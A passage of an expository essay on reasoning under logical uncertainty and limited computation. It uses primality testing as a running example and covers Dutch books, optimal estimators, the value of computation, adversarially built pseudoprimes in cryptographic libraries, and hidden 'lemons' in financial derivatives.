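If the walker had kept dividing, the probability that 7614829 is prime would have risen past 60% once every prime up to 269 had been eliminated, then fallen to zero with the next division, by 271. At each stage, the walker would have been using the correct share of primes for a class of numbers that included this one. The narrowest such class contains only 7614829, and the share of primes in it is zero.

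MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, denies that a problem with a single input can have a meaningful plausibility, by which he means the odds at which someone would accept a fair bet. The best output for such a problem is the true answer, which a trivial program could have written into it. Only a method that covers a whole set of questions can be better or worse at assigning plausibilities. MacFie proposes to score such methods by their average accuracy over the questions that come up in practice. Scoring them by their worst result would not work, because a method that sometimes errs would then do best by always answering "one half". He notes that the same question can belong to different sets, and suspects that some subjectivity will always remain.

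Gottlob Frege, whom MacFie quotes, had a related worry about induction in mathematics. He thought numbers lack the uniformity that makes samples of other things reliable. The worry has some force for 2^400 − 593, since no other number has exactly its properties.

The agent still needs a probability, although MacFie is right that a single number gives it nothing to be calibrated against. It has to build the heap or discard the plan. With these payoffs, building makes sense only if the probability is above 90% and discarding only if it is below, so either choice commits the agent to a range. The agent can defend the method behind its figure. It would treat 2^400 − 595 the same way, by dividing by a few small primes, looking up how common primes are among numbers that none of them divide, and drawing random bases. The prior of 1 in 53 describes how that method performs on numbers that look like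 this one to an agent with limited time.

### Sure losses that are hard to find

Choosing a class supplies a starting figure, but the requirement that the agent's figures fit together on the local algebra needs a separate defence. The usual defence is the Dutch book argument. Pettigrew's reply to it exempts losses that only a completed computation would reveal. Lingamneni limits the argument similarly, counting a set of bets as a Dutch book only if the bettor loses in every outcome he considers possible. In an example from Hacking, a man bets on tails without knowing that the bookmaker's quarter has two heads. He is bound to lose, but the bet is not a Dutch book by this definition because he thinks the coin could land tails.

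Even under this definition, a Dutch book can be extremely hard to find. Lingamneni considers bets on combinations of independent events, such as whether he eats falafel for lunch on each day of January. A Dutch book is then a selection of the bets on offer that makes a profit under all 2,147,483,648 possible patterns of falafel lunches over the 31 days.

He proves that this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient way to solve it would also solve a vast family of search problems efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient solutions to those problems exist. The proof encodes a logical problem as a list of bets. The problem consists of m descriptions of a month, each with three conditions, such as "falafel on the 1st and the 3rd but not on the 4th". For each description there is a bet that costs $1 and pays $(m + 1) if the description is true. Buying the whole list costs $m.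 If every possible month fits at least one description, the buyer always gets back at least $(m + 1) and is sure of a profit. If some month fits none of them, every bet loses in that month, so no selection of bets guarantees a profit. Deciding whether the list contains a sure profit therefore requires deciding whether the descriptions cover every month, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

The person selling these bets may be incoherent even though each price looks fine by itself. Her prices imply a probability of 1/(m + 1) for each description, and these probabilities add up to m/(m + 1), which is less than 1. If the descriptions cover every month, the probabilities should add up to at least 1. Finding the fault could mean searching through all the months.

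Isaac Levi held that such a person is still obliged to come as close as she can to ideal rationality, with the help of education, therapy and "prosthetic devices". Lingamneni finds this unpersuasive. If the standard conjectures about computing are true, a person could write down in minutes problems that no device could be sure of solving before the heat death of the universe. He proposes that a principle can bind a rational agent only if an efficient algorithm exists for following it.

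An opponent can exploit a loss that nobody could find by working from the problem, because the opponent can start with the answer and build the problem around it. For example, someone can multiply two secret primes and sell bets on whether the product is prime. Lingamneni makes the same point about heuristics, the quick methods that usually work, since a malicious opponent can look for the cases where they fail. An agent that bets against such a person takes a risk and should price it like any other dealing with someone better informed, but it is hard to see why the agent should also count as inconsistent.

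The betting argument seems to bind an agent only as far as it could find the loss with a worthwhile amount of effort. In the example with three open possibilities, the agent can check all its prices in moments, so it would have no excuse for paying more for a bet on "n is prime" than for one on "n passes". But a finite set of a hundred independent sentences has 2^100 combinations of truth values, and an agent may have no hope of making its probabilities coherent on a local algebra of that size. Lingamneni concludes that the boundary between such cases is vague. He suggests that an ordinary person might have to recognise a Dutch book in a problem with up to about 16 distinct states, the number of combinations of only four yes-or-no events.

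### Accuracy as a rival standard

In their 2020 journal paper, the one with the licence plate, Kosoy and Appel use another way to decide which probabilities a bounded agent should have. They compare the accuracy of those probabilities with what any other efficient method could achieve.

The definition needs a set of questions and a distribution that specifies how often each one comes up. There is one distribution for each size of problem, k. A function f gives the true answer to each question x. An estimator is an efficient algorithm that takes x and returns a number. Kosoy measures its error by the average of the squared difference between that number and the true answer. An estimator P is optimal if, for every other efficient estimator Q,

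average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k)

where ε(k) is an error that becomes very small, in a sense one has to specify, as the problems get larger.

Average squared error is lowest when the stated probability matches the actual frequency. If 22% of the plates that look alike to the walker are prime, answering q to all of them gives an average error of 0.22(1 − q)² + 0.78q². This is lowest at q = 0.22, where it is about 0.17, compared with 0.22 for answering 0 and 0.25 for answering one half. The true answers can be any bounded quantity, not just yes or no, so f can be a utility function. An optimal estimator then returns something that behaves like an expected utility.

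Suppose an agent gets plans for heaps whose sizes are products of two large random primes. It values a heap at 10 if both primes leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4, and at 0 otherwise. If the size leaves a remainder of 3, one of the primes must leave 3, so the heap is worth 0. If the size leaves a remainder of 1, then either both primes leave 1, as in 65 = 5 × 13, or both leave 3, as in 21 = 3 × 7. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to distinguish these two cases. If no efficient method does better than guessing, the optimal estimate for a heap whose size leaves a remainder of 1 is 5.

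Kosoy proves that optimal estimators share many properties with ordinary probabilities. They are calibrated, so if an estimator gives enough questions a probability between 20% and 30%, roughly that share will have the answer "yes". Adding the estimates for two mutually exclusive possibilities gives an optimal estimate for "one or the other". Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives a conditional probability, if B isn't too rare. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average, so agents who use them with the same distribution and computing limit will usually give similar estimates.

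An optimal estimator need not exist. Kosoy proves that one exists if the agent can efficiently produce practice questions with answers that are right on average. The agent with the heaps can do this by choosing two primes and multiplying them. The estimator in the proof tries every program up to a certain length on the practice questions and keeps the one with the lowest squared error. It may also use a short string of "advice" prepared beforehand, but it needs no advice beyond what the source of practice questions needs. If the advice can be any string, every problem has an optimal estimator of this kind, though working out the advice may take a great deal of computation or even be impossible.

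The estimates depend on the distribution. If the designer of the heaps favoured primes that leave a remainder of 1, so that nine in ten ambiguous sizes had two such prime factors, the best estimate for an ambiguous heap would be 9 instead of 5. The agent could not efficiently compute anything from the size that would reveal the difference.

But this dependence is weaker than it looks, which makes it easier to choose a class. Under some technical conditions, Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator remains optimal when the questions are reweighted by any bounded function that an efficient algorithm can compute, although the guarantee weakens as the favoured questions get rarer. An estimator that is optimal on all numbers is therefore also optimal on odd numbers and on numbers with no small factors. The agent doesn't have to choose between classes that it can efficiently recognise, because an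 optimal estimator already accounts for them. It still needs to know whether the numbers it is given were selected in ways that it can't efficiently recognise.

By this standard, the optimal estimator for primality is the right answer, because the test by Agrawal and colleagues is efficient. An estimate of 22% for a licence plate is therefore not optimal. The walker's figure makes sense for someone limited to a few seconds of mental arithmetic, a far tighter limit than polynomial time. Gaifman's finite set of sentences can represent such a limit, but it doesn't require the figures to be accurate. Kosoy's definition requires accuracy, but only in the long run of ever larger problems. It requires nothing of the estimate for 2^400 − 593 alone, because an estimator could have the wrong answer for that number written into its code and still be optimal.

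## Deciding how many tests to pay for

Kosoy's standard compares estimators that all work within the same computing limit. An agent that spends its own resources on computing has no fixed limit. It can always run another test, so it has to decide when to stop.

### What a computation is worth

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed treating this as a decision like any other. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, separates the expected utility of the best action an agent has found from the cost of finding it, such as the harm caused by delay. The value of computing further is the expected improvement in the action minus the extra cost:

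value of computation = expected utility of the best choice after computing − expected utility of the best choice now − cost of computing

A computation doesn't improve the agent's choice if the agent would choose the same option whatever the result. The result may make that option look better or worse, but the agent expects these changes to average zero, just as it expected seeing a tile's colour to leave its probability unchanged on average.

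*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies this to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care has trouble breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she isn't, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program has her symptoms and a network of 37 linked medical variables, which together determine the probability of respiratory failure. Computing that probability exactly takes too long, so the program computes upper and lower limits that close in on it. On a computer of the time, the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds.

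The uncertainty here is partly about logic, because the result of the program's own calculation is unknown until it finishes. Horvitz and colleagues give the program a probability distribution over that result. If it has to act at once, it uses the mean. Otherwise it keeps computing until the value of computation is no longer positive. In one simulated case in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991), the program stopped after 20 seconds and advised against the ventilator, which is the same advice the completed calculation would have led to.

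Horvitz and colleagues also define the value of perfect computation as the value of having the final answer immediately and without using any resources. No real computation about the same question can be worth more.

### Fifteen tests for one heap

Suppose an agent has a plan for a heap whose size has a 1/693 probability of being prime, as before, but the stakes are higher. Building the heap gains 100 if the size is prime and loses 10,000 if it is composite. Discarding the plan is worth 0. Each Miller–Rabin test costs 0.01, and the agent assumes the worst case, in which a composite passes each test with probability 1/4.

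If p is the probability that the number is prime, building is worth 100p − 10,000(1 − p), which is positive only if the odds on "prime" are better than 100 to 1. The odds start at 1 to 692, and each test the number passes multiplies them by 4. After eight passes they are 65,536 to 692, or about 95 to 1, which is just too low. After nine they are about 379 to 1, so the agent should build if it has to choose then.

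It can do better by testing further. Another test helps only if it exposes a composite, which saves 10,000. A composite fails a test with probability 3/4, so the next test is worth 7,500 times the probability that the number is composite, before subtracting the test's cost.

| Passes so far | Odds on "prime" | Expected utility of building | Gain from one more test, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
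| 0 | 1 : 692 | −9,985 | 0 |
| 7 | 24 : 1 | −309 | 0 |
| 8 | 95 : 1 | −5.5 | 72.8 |
| 9 | 379 : 1 | 73.4 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 1,515 : 1 | 93.3 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 24,000 : 1 | 99.6 | 0.31 |
| 14 | 388,000 : 1 | 99.97 | 0.019 |
| 15 | 1,550,000 : 1 | 99.99 | 0.005 |

After fourteen passes, another test is worth nearly twice its price, but after fifteen it is worth only about half its price, so the agent should stop testing and build. Planning a longer series of tests wouldn't justify a sixteenth. The chance that the number is composite is by then about 1 in 1.55 million, so even perfect computation would be worth only 0.0064, less than the price of one test.

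The price of a test has little effect on when to stop, because each pass cuts the value of the next test by about three quarters. If tests cost ten times as much, the agent should stop after thirteen. The same method applies to the earlier plan that gained 10 or lost 90. After six passes, that plan was not worth building, but a seventh test was worth about 5.3 before subtracting its cost, because a pass would have changed the decision.

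### Why looking one test ahead fails

An agent that runs a test only when the gain from that test alone, shown in the last column of the table, is more than 0.01 will discard the plan without testing it. The gain from the first test is zero because the agent will discard the plan whether the number passes or fails, and the same is true of each of the first eight tests.

This is a mistake. Suppose instead that the agent tests the number until it fails once or passes fifteen times, and builds only if the number passes all fifteen. One number in 693 is prime, so this strategy earns an average of 100/693, or 0.144, before paying for tests. Composites that pass all fifteen tests reduce that by only about 0.00001. Three quarters of composites fail the first test, so the agent buys only 1.35 tests on average, for 0.0135. Its average profit is about 0.131 per plan.

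*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) calls the rule that looks one step ahead the myopic policy. It proves that whenever the myopic policy computes, the best policy does too, so the myopic policy can stop too early but never too late. It also proves that an agent should stop if the myopic policy would stop now and at every later point the agent could reach. This condition holds after fifteen passes, since every further test is worth less than the one before. It doesn't hold at the start, because the agent could reach eight passes, where the next test is worth 72.8.

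A better definition of the value of a computation, from *Learning to select computations* (2017), is the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. By this definition, the first test on the heap is worth 0.131. But the agent has to know the best way to continue. This is easy for the heap, because the agent can stop after one failure and otherwise only the number of passes matters. It is harder in most problems, where many different sequences of results are possible.

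Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. For the heap, this gives the best policy, since every test is about the same option. In simulated choices among 25 options with unknown chances of success, the blinkered policy did better than all the others they tried. The myopic policy soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. They also used a related estimate to decide when a program playing the board game Go should stop simulating games and make its move. On a small board, the modified program won up to 64% of its games against the original method.

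The value of a computation also depends on the agent's other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option C has a known value. A is therefore worth 0 on average and B is worth 1. If C is worth −2, evaluating B alone gains nothing, because the agent would choose B even if it were worth only 0.25. Evaluating A gains 0.25 on average, because half the time the agent switches to A and gets 1.5 instead of 1. But if C is worth 1, evaluating B gains 0.375 on average, more than evaluating A does, because the agent can switch to C if B is worth only 0.25. So an agent can't give each computation a fixed score that ignores the other options and always run the highest-scoring one.

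Hay and colleagues prove that under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. For the heap, that limit is 0.144/0.01, or about 14 tests, and the actual average is 1.35. Individual cases can exceed the limit. If the number is prime, the agent runs all fifteen tests at a total cost of 0.15, which is slightly more than a perfect answer was worth at the start.

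The number of tests worth running may have no upper limit. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulated success of the uncertain option doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. If simulations are cheap enough, the best policy is to continue while the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. A success followed by a failure returns the odds to where they started, and this can happen any number of times. (The chance that two results cancel is 4/9, not the 1/3 printed in the paper.) The heap has a limit of fifteen tests because passes can't cancel; they accumulate unless a failure settles the question.

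### Choosing an algorithm and paying to run it

In *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) model an agent that chooses an entire algorithm for selecting an action. They represent the algorithm as a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. The agent's utility depends on both the action and the algorithm's complexity, which can mean its running time, memory use, size or even the difficulty of thinking of it.

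In the main example, someone is asked whether a number is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. Many people without a computer would pass on any number that wasn't obviously prime or composite. The model can justify this, because an algorithm that always answers correctly may take too much computation to be worth running.

If the agent chooses its algorithm after seeing the number, the best algorithm is one that prints the right answer immediately, but the agent doesn't know whether that is the one that prints "prime" or the one that prints "not prime". Halpern and Pass deal with this by letting the accuracy and running time of each algorithm depend on an unknown state of the world. Some of these states are mathematically impossible, such as one where a composite number is prime. They serve much the same purpose as Hacking's personal possibilities,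 and they also allow the agent to be unsure how long a computation will take, which Lingamneni had thought a serious difficulty.

For the heap, the agent can compare programs with different test limits. Each program runs tests until one fails or it reaches its limit, and builds if the number passes them all.

| Program | Expected utility per plan |
|---|---|
| Discard without testing | 0 |
| Up to 5 tests | −9.62 |
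| Up to 8 tests | −0.0215 |
| Up to 9 tests | 0.0928 |
| Up to 10 tests | 0.1213 |
| Up to 15 tests | 0.1308 |
| Up to 20 tests | 0.1307 |
| Up to 100 tests | 0.1295 |

This comparison avoids the myopic mistake of valuing the first test by itself. It also shows when exact evaluation is worthwhile. A program that starts with a proof is never wrong, but it does better than the fifteen-test program only if the proof costs less than about 0.0135, which is slightly more than a single test costs.

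Halpern and Pass also define the value of computational information, the gain from learning something that makes a computation easier or more reliable. They imagine a number worth $1,000,000, locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Under standard theory, learning the first 20 digits has no value, since they reveal nothing about the number inside. But if the agent has time for 2^20 attempts, knowing those digits raises its chance of opening the safe from about one in a million to certainty, and the expected prize from about 95 cents to $1,000,000. Horvitz's measure differs slightly because it concerns the gain from running a computation, not from learning something that helps with one.

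The value of learning a perfect algorithm depends on the inputs the agent expects. Halpern and Pass consider a smaller version of the primality problem, with numbers below 2^40, where a right answer is worth 10 and declining to answer is worth 1. About 96% of these numbers are composite, so if the number is drawn at random, always answering "not prime" does almost as well as a perfect algorithm. They put this value at close to 9 if primes and composites are equally likely.

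An agent that loses utility by gathering evidence can form beliefs that look biased. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe someone who loses a little utility for each signal she reads about a yes-or-no question. Once she is confident enough, another signal isn't worth the loss, so only the early evidence affects her belief. Two people who start with slightly different beliefs can read the same evidence in the same order, stop at different points, and reach opposite conclusions. The heap agent has the same weakness after fifteen passes, although its chance of being wrong is tiny.

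### Paying to decide whether to compute

These calculations also take computing. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their agent needs probabilities for each algorithm's running time and accuracy, and that working these out may take a lot of computing. The agent could take that into account too, but doing so would require a further calculation, which also uses resources. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) argues that reasoning about the resources used in reasoning therefore leads to an infinite regress.

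The regress is harmless for the heap because finding the stopping point takes only a few dozen small sums, far less work than a single test. It is a bigger problem elsewhere. Horvitz and Rutledge found that calculating the value of computation exactly could take a significant part of the time needed to solve the original problem. Their program used a one-step estimate instead and accounted for the short time needed to make it.

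One response to the regress is to accept an imperfect decision at the highest level. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), which calls the regress "Hamlet's problem", takes this approach and allows reasoning about reasoning without requiring it. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, support it with experiments on choosing which measurements to make before acting. In these experiments, rough estimates of the value of information saved a lot of computing and hardly reduced the final rewards.

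The heap shows when a rough estimate is good enough. An agent that sets its limit at 100 tests instead of 15 loses only about 0.001 per plan, because few numbers stay in testing long enough to get the extra tests. But an agent that sets its limit at five loses 9.62 per plan, and one that uses the myopic rule never starts testing. So an agent needs to know which kind of error would lose more, as well as that its estimate is roughly right.

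### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by judging the agent's program instead of its individual steps. I. J. Good had defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. As Russell and Subramanian interpret this, the agent must find the best deliberation for each decision, which is often harder than making the decision. They instead call an agent bounded optimal if its program has the highest expected utility in its environment of all the programs its machine can run.

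Under this standard, time a program spends reasoning about reasoning counts against it like any other delay. Only its performance matters, whether it estimates the value of computation at every step or follows a fixed rule such as "stop after fifteen passes".

Some program can always meet the standard, because a computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as all the others. A computer with eight megabytes of memory, for example, can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Perfect rationality isn't always achievable in this way, since no program can find the perfect chess move every time within tournament time limits.

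Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for some simple machines. If each available procedure takes a fixed time and each unit of time lowers utility by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. If the agent with the heap could only run tests in fixed batches, it should choose a batch of ten, worth about 0.035 per plan. A program that can stop at the first failure is worth 0.131. The bounded optimal program therefore depends on which programs the machine can run.

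They also simulated a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives, which happens at unpredictable times. The best program ran a series of neural networks from fast to slow and used the best answer available when time ran out. At about six letters a minute, it did around 7% better than the best single network, without using any extra computing power.

But someone still has to find the best program, and that search also takes computing. Bounded optimality moves this work to a designer, who can do it before the agent has to act and use the result for many decisions. An agent facing a new kind of problem without a designer has to do the search itself, with no guidance on how long to continue. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that bounded optimality and type II rationality coincide for a single decision, so the original difficulty returns.

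They proved their results only for very simple agents. They expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from, so they proposed a weaker standard. A program meets this standard if, in sufficiently complex environments, it would do at least as well as any other program when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. They left open how the theory should treat an agent that learns, since it may need to keep rewriting its program.

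The standard also requires a probability distribution over the situations the agent will face, and the best program for one distribution can be worse than doing nothing under another. If only 1 plan in 10,000 were for a prime heap, the fifteen-test program would earn about 0.010 per plan and spend about 0.013 on tests. The best program would then discard every plan untested.

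## Options made by someone who knows the test

The best program for testing heaps depends on where the plans come from. Suppose they now come from a seller who earns a fee for every heap the agent builds, prime or not, and who has read the agent's program. The agent has its original payoffs, 10 for a prime heap and −90 for a composite one, so it should build only if the odds that the heap is prime are better than 9 to 1.

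### Building a composite that passes

If the agent always uses the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, the seller can offer a heap of 3,215,031,751. This number passes the test with all four bases, but it is 151 × 751 × 28,351.

It is a Carmichael number, and each of its three prime factors leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. For numbers like this, the Miller–Rabin test amounts to comparing signs. A base a has the sign + for a prime p if it leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by p, and the sign − otherwise. The test computes a^d, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p if the sign is +, and p − 1 if it is −. The number passes exactly when a has the same sign for all three primes.

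| Base | Sign for 151 | Sign for 751 | Sign for 28,351 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | + | + | + | Passes |
| 3 | − | − | − | Passes |
| 5 | + | + | + | Passes |
| 7 | − | − | − | Passes |
| 11 | + | − | − | Fails |

A seller can arrange the signs in advance, because the sign of a prime base a for a prime p depends only on the remainder of p on division by 4a. Arnault (1995), in *Rabin-Miller primality test*, computed composites that pass with the fixed bases then used by ScratchPad, a computer algebra system. In another paper from the same year he gave a general method. With three prime factors, it works like this:

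1. List the bases the buyer will use.
2. Choose two multipliers and define the second and third primes from the first. In the example the multipliers are 5 and 189, since 750 = 5 × 150 and 28,350 = 189 × 150.
3. For each base, find the remainders of the first prime that give the base a minus sign for all three primes. (Three plus signs would also pass, but the method doesn't need them.)
4. Combine these conditions, and the ones that make the product a Carmichael number, into a single condition on the first prime.
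5. Try numbers that meet the condition until all three factors are prime.

Each extra base adds only one more condition, so the method can handle lists of hundreds of bases. Other tests have the same weakness. *Ours goes to 211* (2026) gives composites that pass the Solovay–Strassen test, another randomised primality test, with every base up to 211.

A prime passes with every base, and so does a composite built for the agent's list. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 1 : 1, and the odds don't move:

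(1 : 692) × (1 : 1) = (1 : 692)

Lengthening the list doesn't help if the seller can read the new list.

Even a few such composites greatly weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose the seller builds only a tenth of the composites on offer and all the others fail. A composite then passes with probability 1/10, so the likelihood ratio is 10:1, however many fixed bases the agent uses. Two passes with random bases would guarantee a ratio of at least 16:1.

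### Drawing the bases after the number arrives

The seller can't arrange the signs of a base that the agent hasn't drawn yet. Three signs can form eight patterns, and all the signs match in two of them, so a composite like 3,215,031,751 passes about a quarter of the time when the base is random. Rabin's limit means that no other construction can pass more often. Once the seller has committed to a number, each pass with a fresh random base again has a likelihood ratio of at least 4 : 1.

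The prior of 1 in 693, however, assumed a random draw. A seller who profits from composites might offer a prime only once in a million plans. If the agent kept its old prior, it would build after seven passes, when the true odds of a prime could be as low as 16,384 to 999,999, or a probability of 1.6%. At that probability, building has an expected utility of −88.4.

With the new prior, the agent needs twelve passes:

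(1 : 999,999) × (16,777,216 : 1) ≈ 16.8 : 1

This gives a probability of at least 94.4% and an expected utility of at least 4.4. If the seller were a thousand times less likely to offer a prime, the agent would need only five more passes. So a rough estimate of the seller's dishonesty is enough, provided that the agent errs on the side of suspicion and tests take little computation. The agent must still use the worst-case limit of 1/4.

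The agent should also expect repeated attempts. If it runs only two tests, a well-built composite passes both one time in 16, and a seller who loses nothing when a composite is rejected can keep sending them until one passes.

### What deployed software accepted

People have reasons to pass off composites as primes. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two parties agree on a secret over an open line by using a large prime p and often a smaller prime q that divides p − 1. An eavesdropper's work depends on the square root of the largest prime factor of q. The eavesdropper needs about 2^128 steps if q is a 256-bit prime, but only about 2^64 if q is secretly the product of two 128-bit primes.

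The numbers often come from somebody else. For example, the messaging service Telegram sends them to users from its server. In 2016 the developers of socat, a data transfer tool, announced that a 1,024-bit number used as a prime in their program was composite. Since they didn't know how it had been chosen, they couldn't rule out a deliberate trapdoor.

Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, examined primality tests in 14 software libraries, most of them cryptographic, and tried to build composite numbers that each test would accept as prime. The table shows some of their results.

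| Library | How it chose bases | Documented chance that a composite passes k tests | Highest chance achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1-pre6 | At random, with only two tests for 2,048-bit numbers | Below 2^−80 by default | 1 in 16 |
| GNU GMP 6.1.2 | Pseudorandomly, but always the same bases for the same number | 1/4^k | 100% for up to 15 tests |
| Mini-GMP 6.1.2 | From the formula x² + x + 41 | 1/4^k | 100% for up to 101 tests |
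| JSBN 1.4 | At random from the primes below 1,000 | Below 1/2^k | 100% |
| LibTomMath 1.0.1 | In order from a list of 256 primes | 1/4^k | 100% |
| Botan 2.6.0 | At random | Not given | 1/4^k |
| Java 10 | At random, followed by a Lucas test | Below 1/2^k | No success for numbers of 100 bits or more |

One of the three main causes of the failures is that some libraries, such as JSBN and LibTomMath, took their bases from fixed lists. JSBN chose from its list at random, but this made no difference, because Albrecht and colleagues built a 4,279-bit composite that passes the test with any of the 168 primes below 1,000 as the base. Random choice helps only if some of the possible bases would show that the number is composite.

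GMP chose its bases with a random number generator that started from the same state every time, so anyone could work out which bases it would use for a given number. Albrecht and colleagues searched among composites that pass a single test about a quarter of the time until they found one that passed all fifteen tests, the minimum that GMP's documentation recommended. The search took 33,885 hours of processor time on 872 cores. The resulting 1,024-bit number will pass those fifteen tests on every copy of that version. A user who trusted the documentation would have assigned the passes a likelihood ratio of more than a billion to one, but for this number the ratio was one to one.

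OpenSSL chose its bases at random but used too few. It took the number of tests from a table based on Damgård and colleagues' average-case error bounds, which hold only for numbers the program generates itself. For a number sent by a stranger, the 2^−80 bound doesn't apply, and the only guarantee is that a composite passes two tests with probability at most 1/16.

A flawed primality test doesn't always make an attack possible. OpenSSL accepted Diffie–Hellman numbers only if p = 2q + 1 and both p and q passed the test. Albrecht and colleagues had no way to build useful composites that met this condition. Bouncy Castle, another library, checked p with a single test and didn't check q.

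Some developers had responded by the time the paper appeared. WolfSSL's developers had switched to pseudorandom bases, Botan's had increased the number of tests and added a Lucas test, and LibTomMath's planned to replace their fixed bases. OpenSSL's default remained weak against numbers chosen to fool it, and GMP, Mini-GMP and Cryptlib had not changed. The developer of Catacomb, a library outside the survey, later adopted a stronger test because of the paper, though Catacomb already ran 32 tests with random bases. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson proposed a test that takes only a number and comes with a guarantee for every input, so developers don't have to decide how many tests to run.

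The stronger test that Albrecht and colleagues recommend is Baillie–PSW. It combines one Miller–Rabin test with base 2 and one Lucas test, and takes about as long as three Miller–Rabin tests. Nobody knows of a composite that passes both parts, and none exists below 2^64. But the test makes no random choices, and Carl Pomerance has given an informal argument that infinitely many composites pass it. No theorem sets a minimum likelihood ratio for a pass. The agent has to trust that the seller hasn't found a composite that every mathematician who looked for one has missed. That is probably true of most sellers, but Miller–Rabin with twenty or thirty random bases gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the seller knows.

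An honest seller of primes can also prove that a number is prime by attaching a certificate of the kind FastECPP produces. The agent can check the certificate without trusting the seller. Sellers in other markets may have no equivalent.

### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes such a market, using a model first presented in 2010. The market is for derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on other assets. A bank might bundle many mortgages and sell a derivative that pays unless too many borrowers default. Losses on individual loans should largely average out, so the buyer needs to know less about each one.

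The model works as follows:

1. The bank holds loans in N classes, such as loans to borrowers in one state with similar credit scores. Each class contains the same number of loans.
2. Some classes are "lemons", in which every loan defaults. In the other classes, each loan defaults with probability 1/2, independently of loans in other classes.
3. The number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2n. The buyer knows this, but only the bank knows which classes are lemons.
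4. The bank creates M derivatives, each based on D loans from D different classes. Every loan goes into exactly one derivative.
5. In the simplest version, a derivative pays a fixed amount if the number of defaults stays at or below a threshold, and nothing otherwise.
6. All the buyers can see which loans are in which derivatives.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 classes of 100 loans each and divides the loans among 1,000 derivatives of 100 loans each. A derivative fails if more than 65 of its loans default. With no lemons, a derivative has about 50 defaults and fails about once in 1,100 cases. Now suppose 100 of the classes are lemons. If the bank assigns the loans at random, each derivative gets about ten loans from lemon classes, and about 17 of the 1,000 derivatives fail.

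The bank can do better for itself by putting 40 lemons into each of 100 derivatives and spreading the rest evenly. Each of those 100 derivatives is then expected to have about 70 defaults and fails 88% of the time. In total, about 94 derivatives fail instead of 17, although the bank hasn't added any bad loans. It collects whatever the loans pay and owes nothing on the derivatives that fail, so it profits from the difference. Arora and colleagues call the set of overloaded derivatives a "booby trap".

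A graph of the portfolio has a dot for each class, a dot for each derivative, and a line wherever a derivative contains a loan from a class. The lines are random unless someone has tampered with the portfolio. In that case, unusually many lines connect the lemon classes to the overloaded derivatives, forming a dense subgraph hidden among the other lines.

In the small example, a buyer could find the trap easily. Two ordinary derivatives share about 10 classes, but two overloaded ones share about 20, so a program could compare all the pairs and pick out the suspicious group. The trap is a serious problem only when the portfolio is much larger and the bank chooses its proportions carefully.

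### What the buyer loses

A buyer with unlimited computing power is safe at any size. It can list every possible set of 2n classes and check whether any set appears too often in some group of derivatives. A random assignment almost never produces such a pattern, so finding one is overwhelming evidence of tampering. If the buyer finds none, the loss from lemons is small. But with only 1,000 classes, there are already more than 10^139 ways to choose 100 of them, so no real buyer could use this method on a large portfolio.

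Arora and colleagues measure the buyer's loss as how much less the derivatives pay on average with 2n lemon classes, placed as harmfully as possible, than with none. If the bank sold the loans directly, 2n lemon classes would lower the payment by n, since each good class pays 1/2 on average. The table gives the losses for a million classes and 100,000 derivatives of 10,000 loans each. The figures come from the paper's formulas without constant factors, so they show only the approximate scale.

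| Product | Loss if the buyer can rule out a trap | Loss if the buyer can't |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | n | n |
| Derivatives that pay all or nothing | 0.1n | 3.2n |
| Derivatives that lose value gradually past the threshold | 0.001n | 0.03n |

For a buyer with unlimited computing power, derivatives reduce the harm from the bank's private knowledge, as economists expect. For a real buyer, whose computing power is limited, all-or-nothing derivatives make the harm worse than having no derivatives. The loss can exceed the value of the lemons because a few extra defaults wipe out a derivative's whole payment, including the part that good loans would have covered. Derivatives that lose value gradually avoid this because one default can reduce the payment by at most the value of one loan. The effect is strongest for all-or-nothing products built out of other derivatives. A buyer who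 can rule out a trap loses almost nothing on these products, while one who can't may lose nearly everything the products could have paid.

### A test that can't tell the difference

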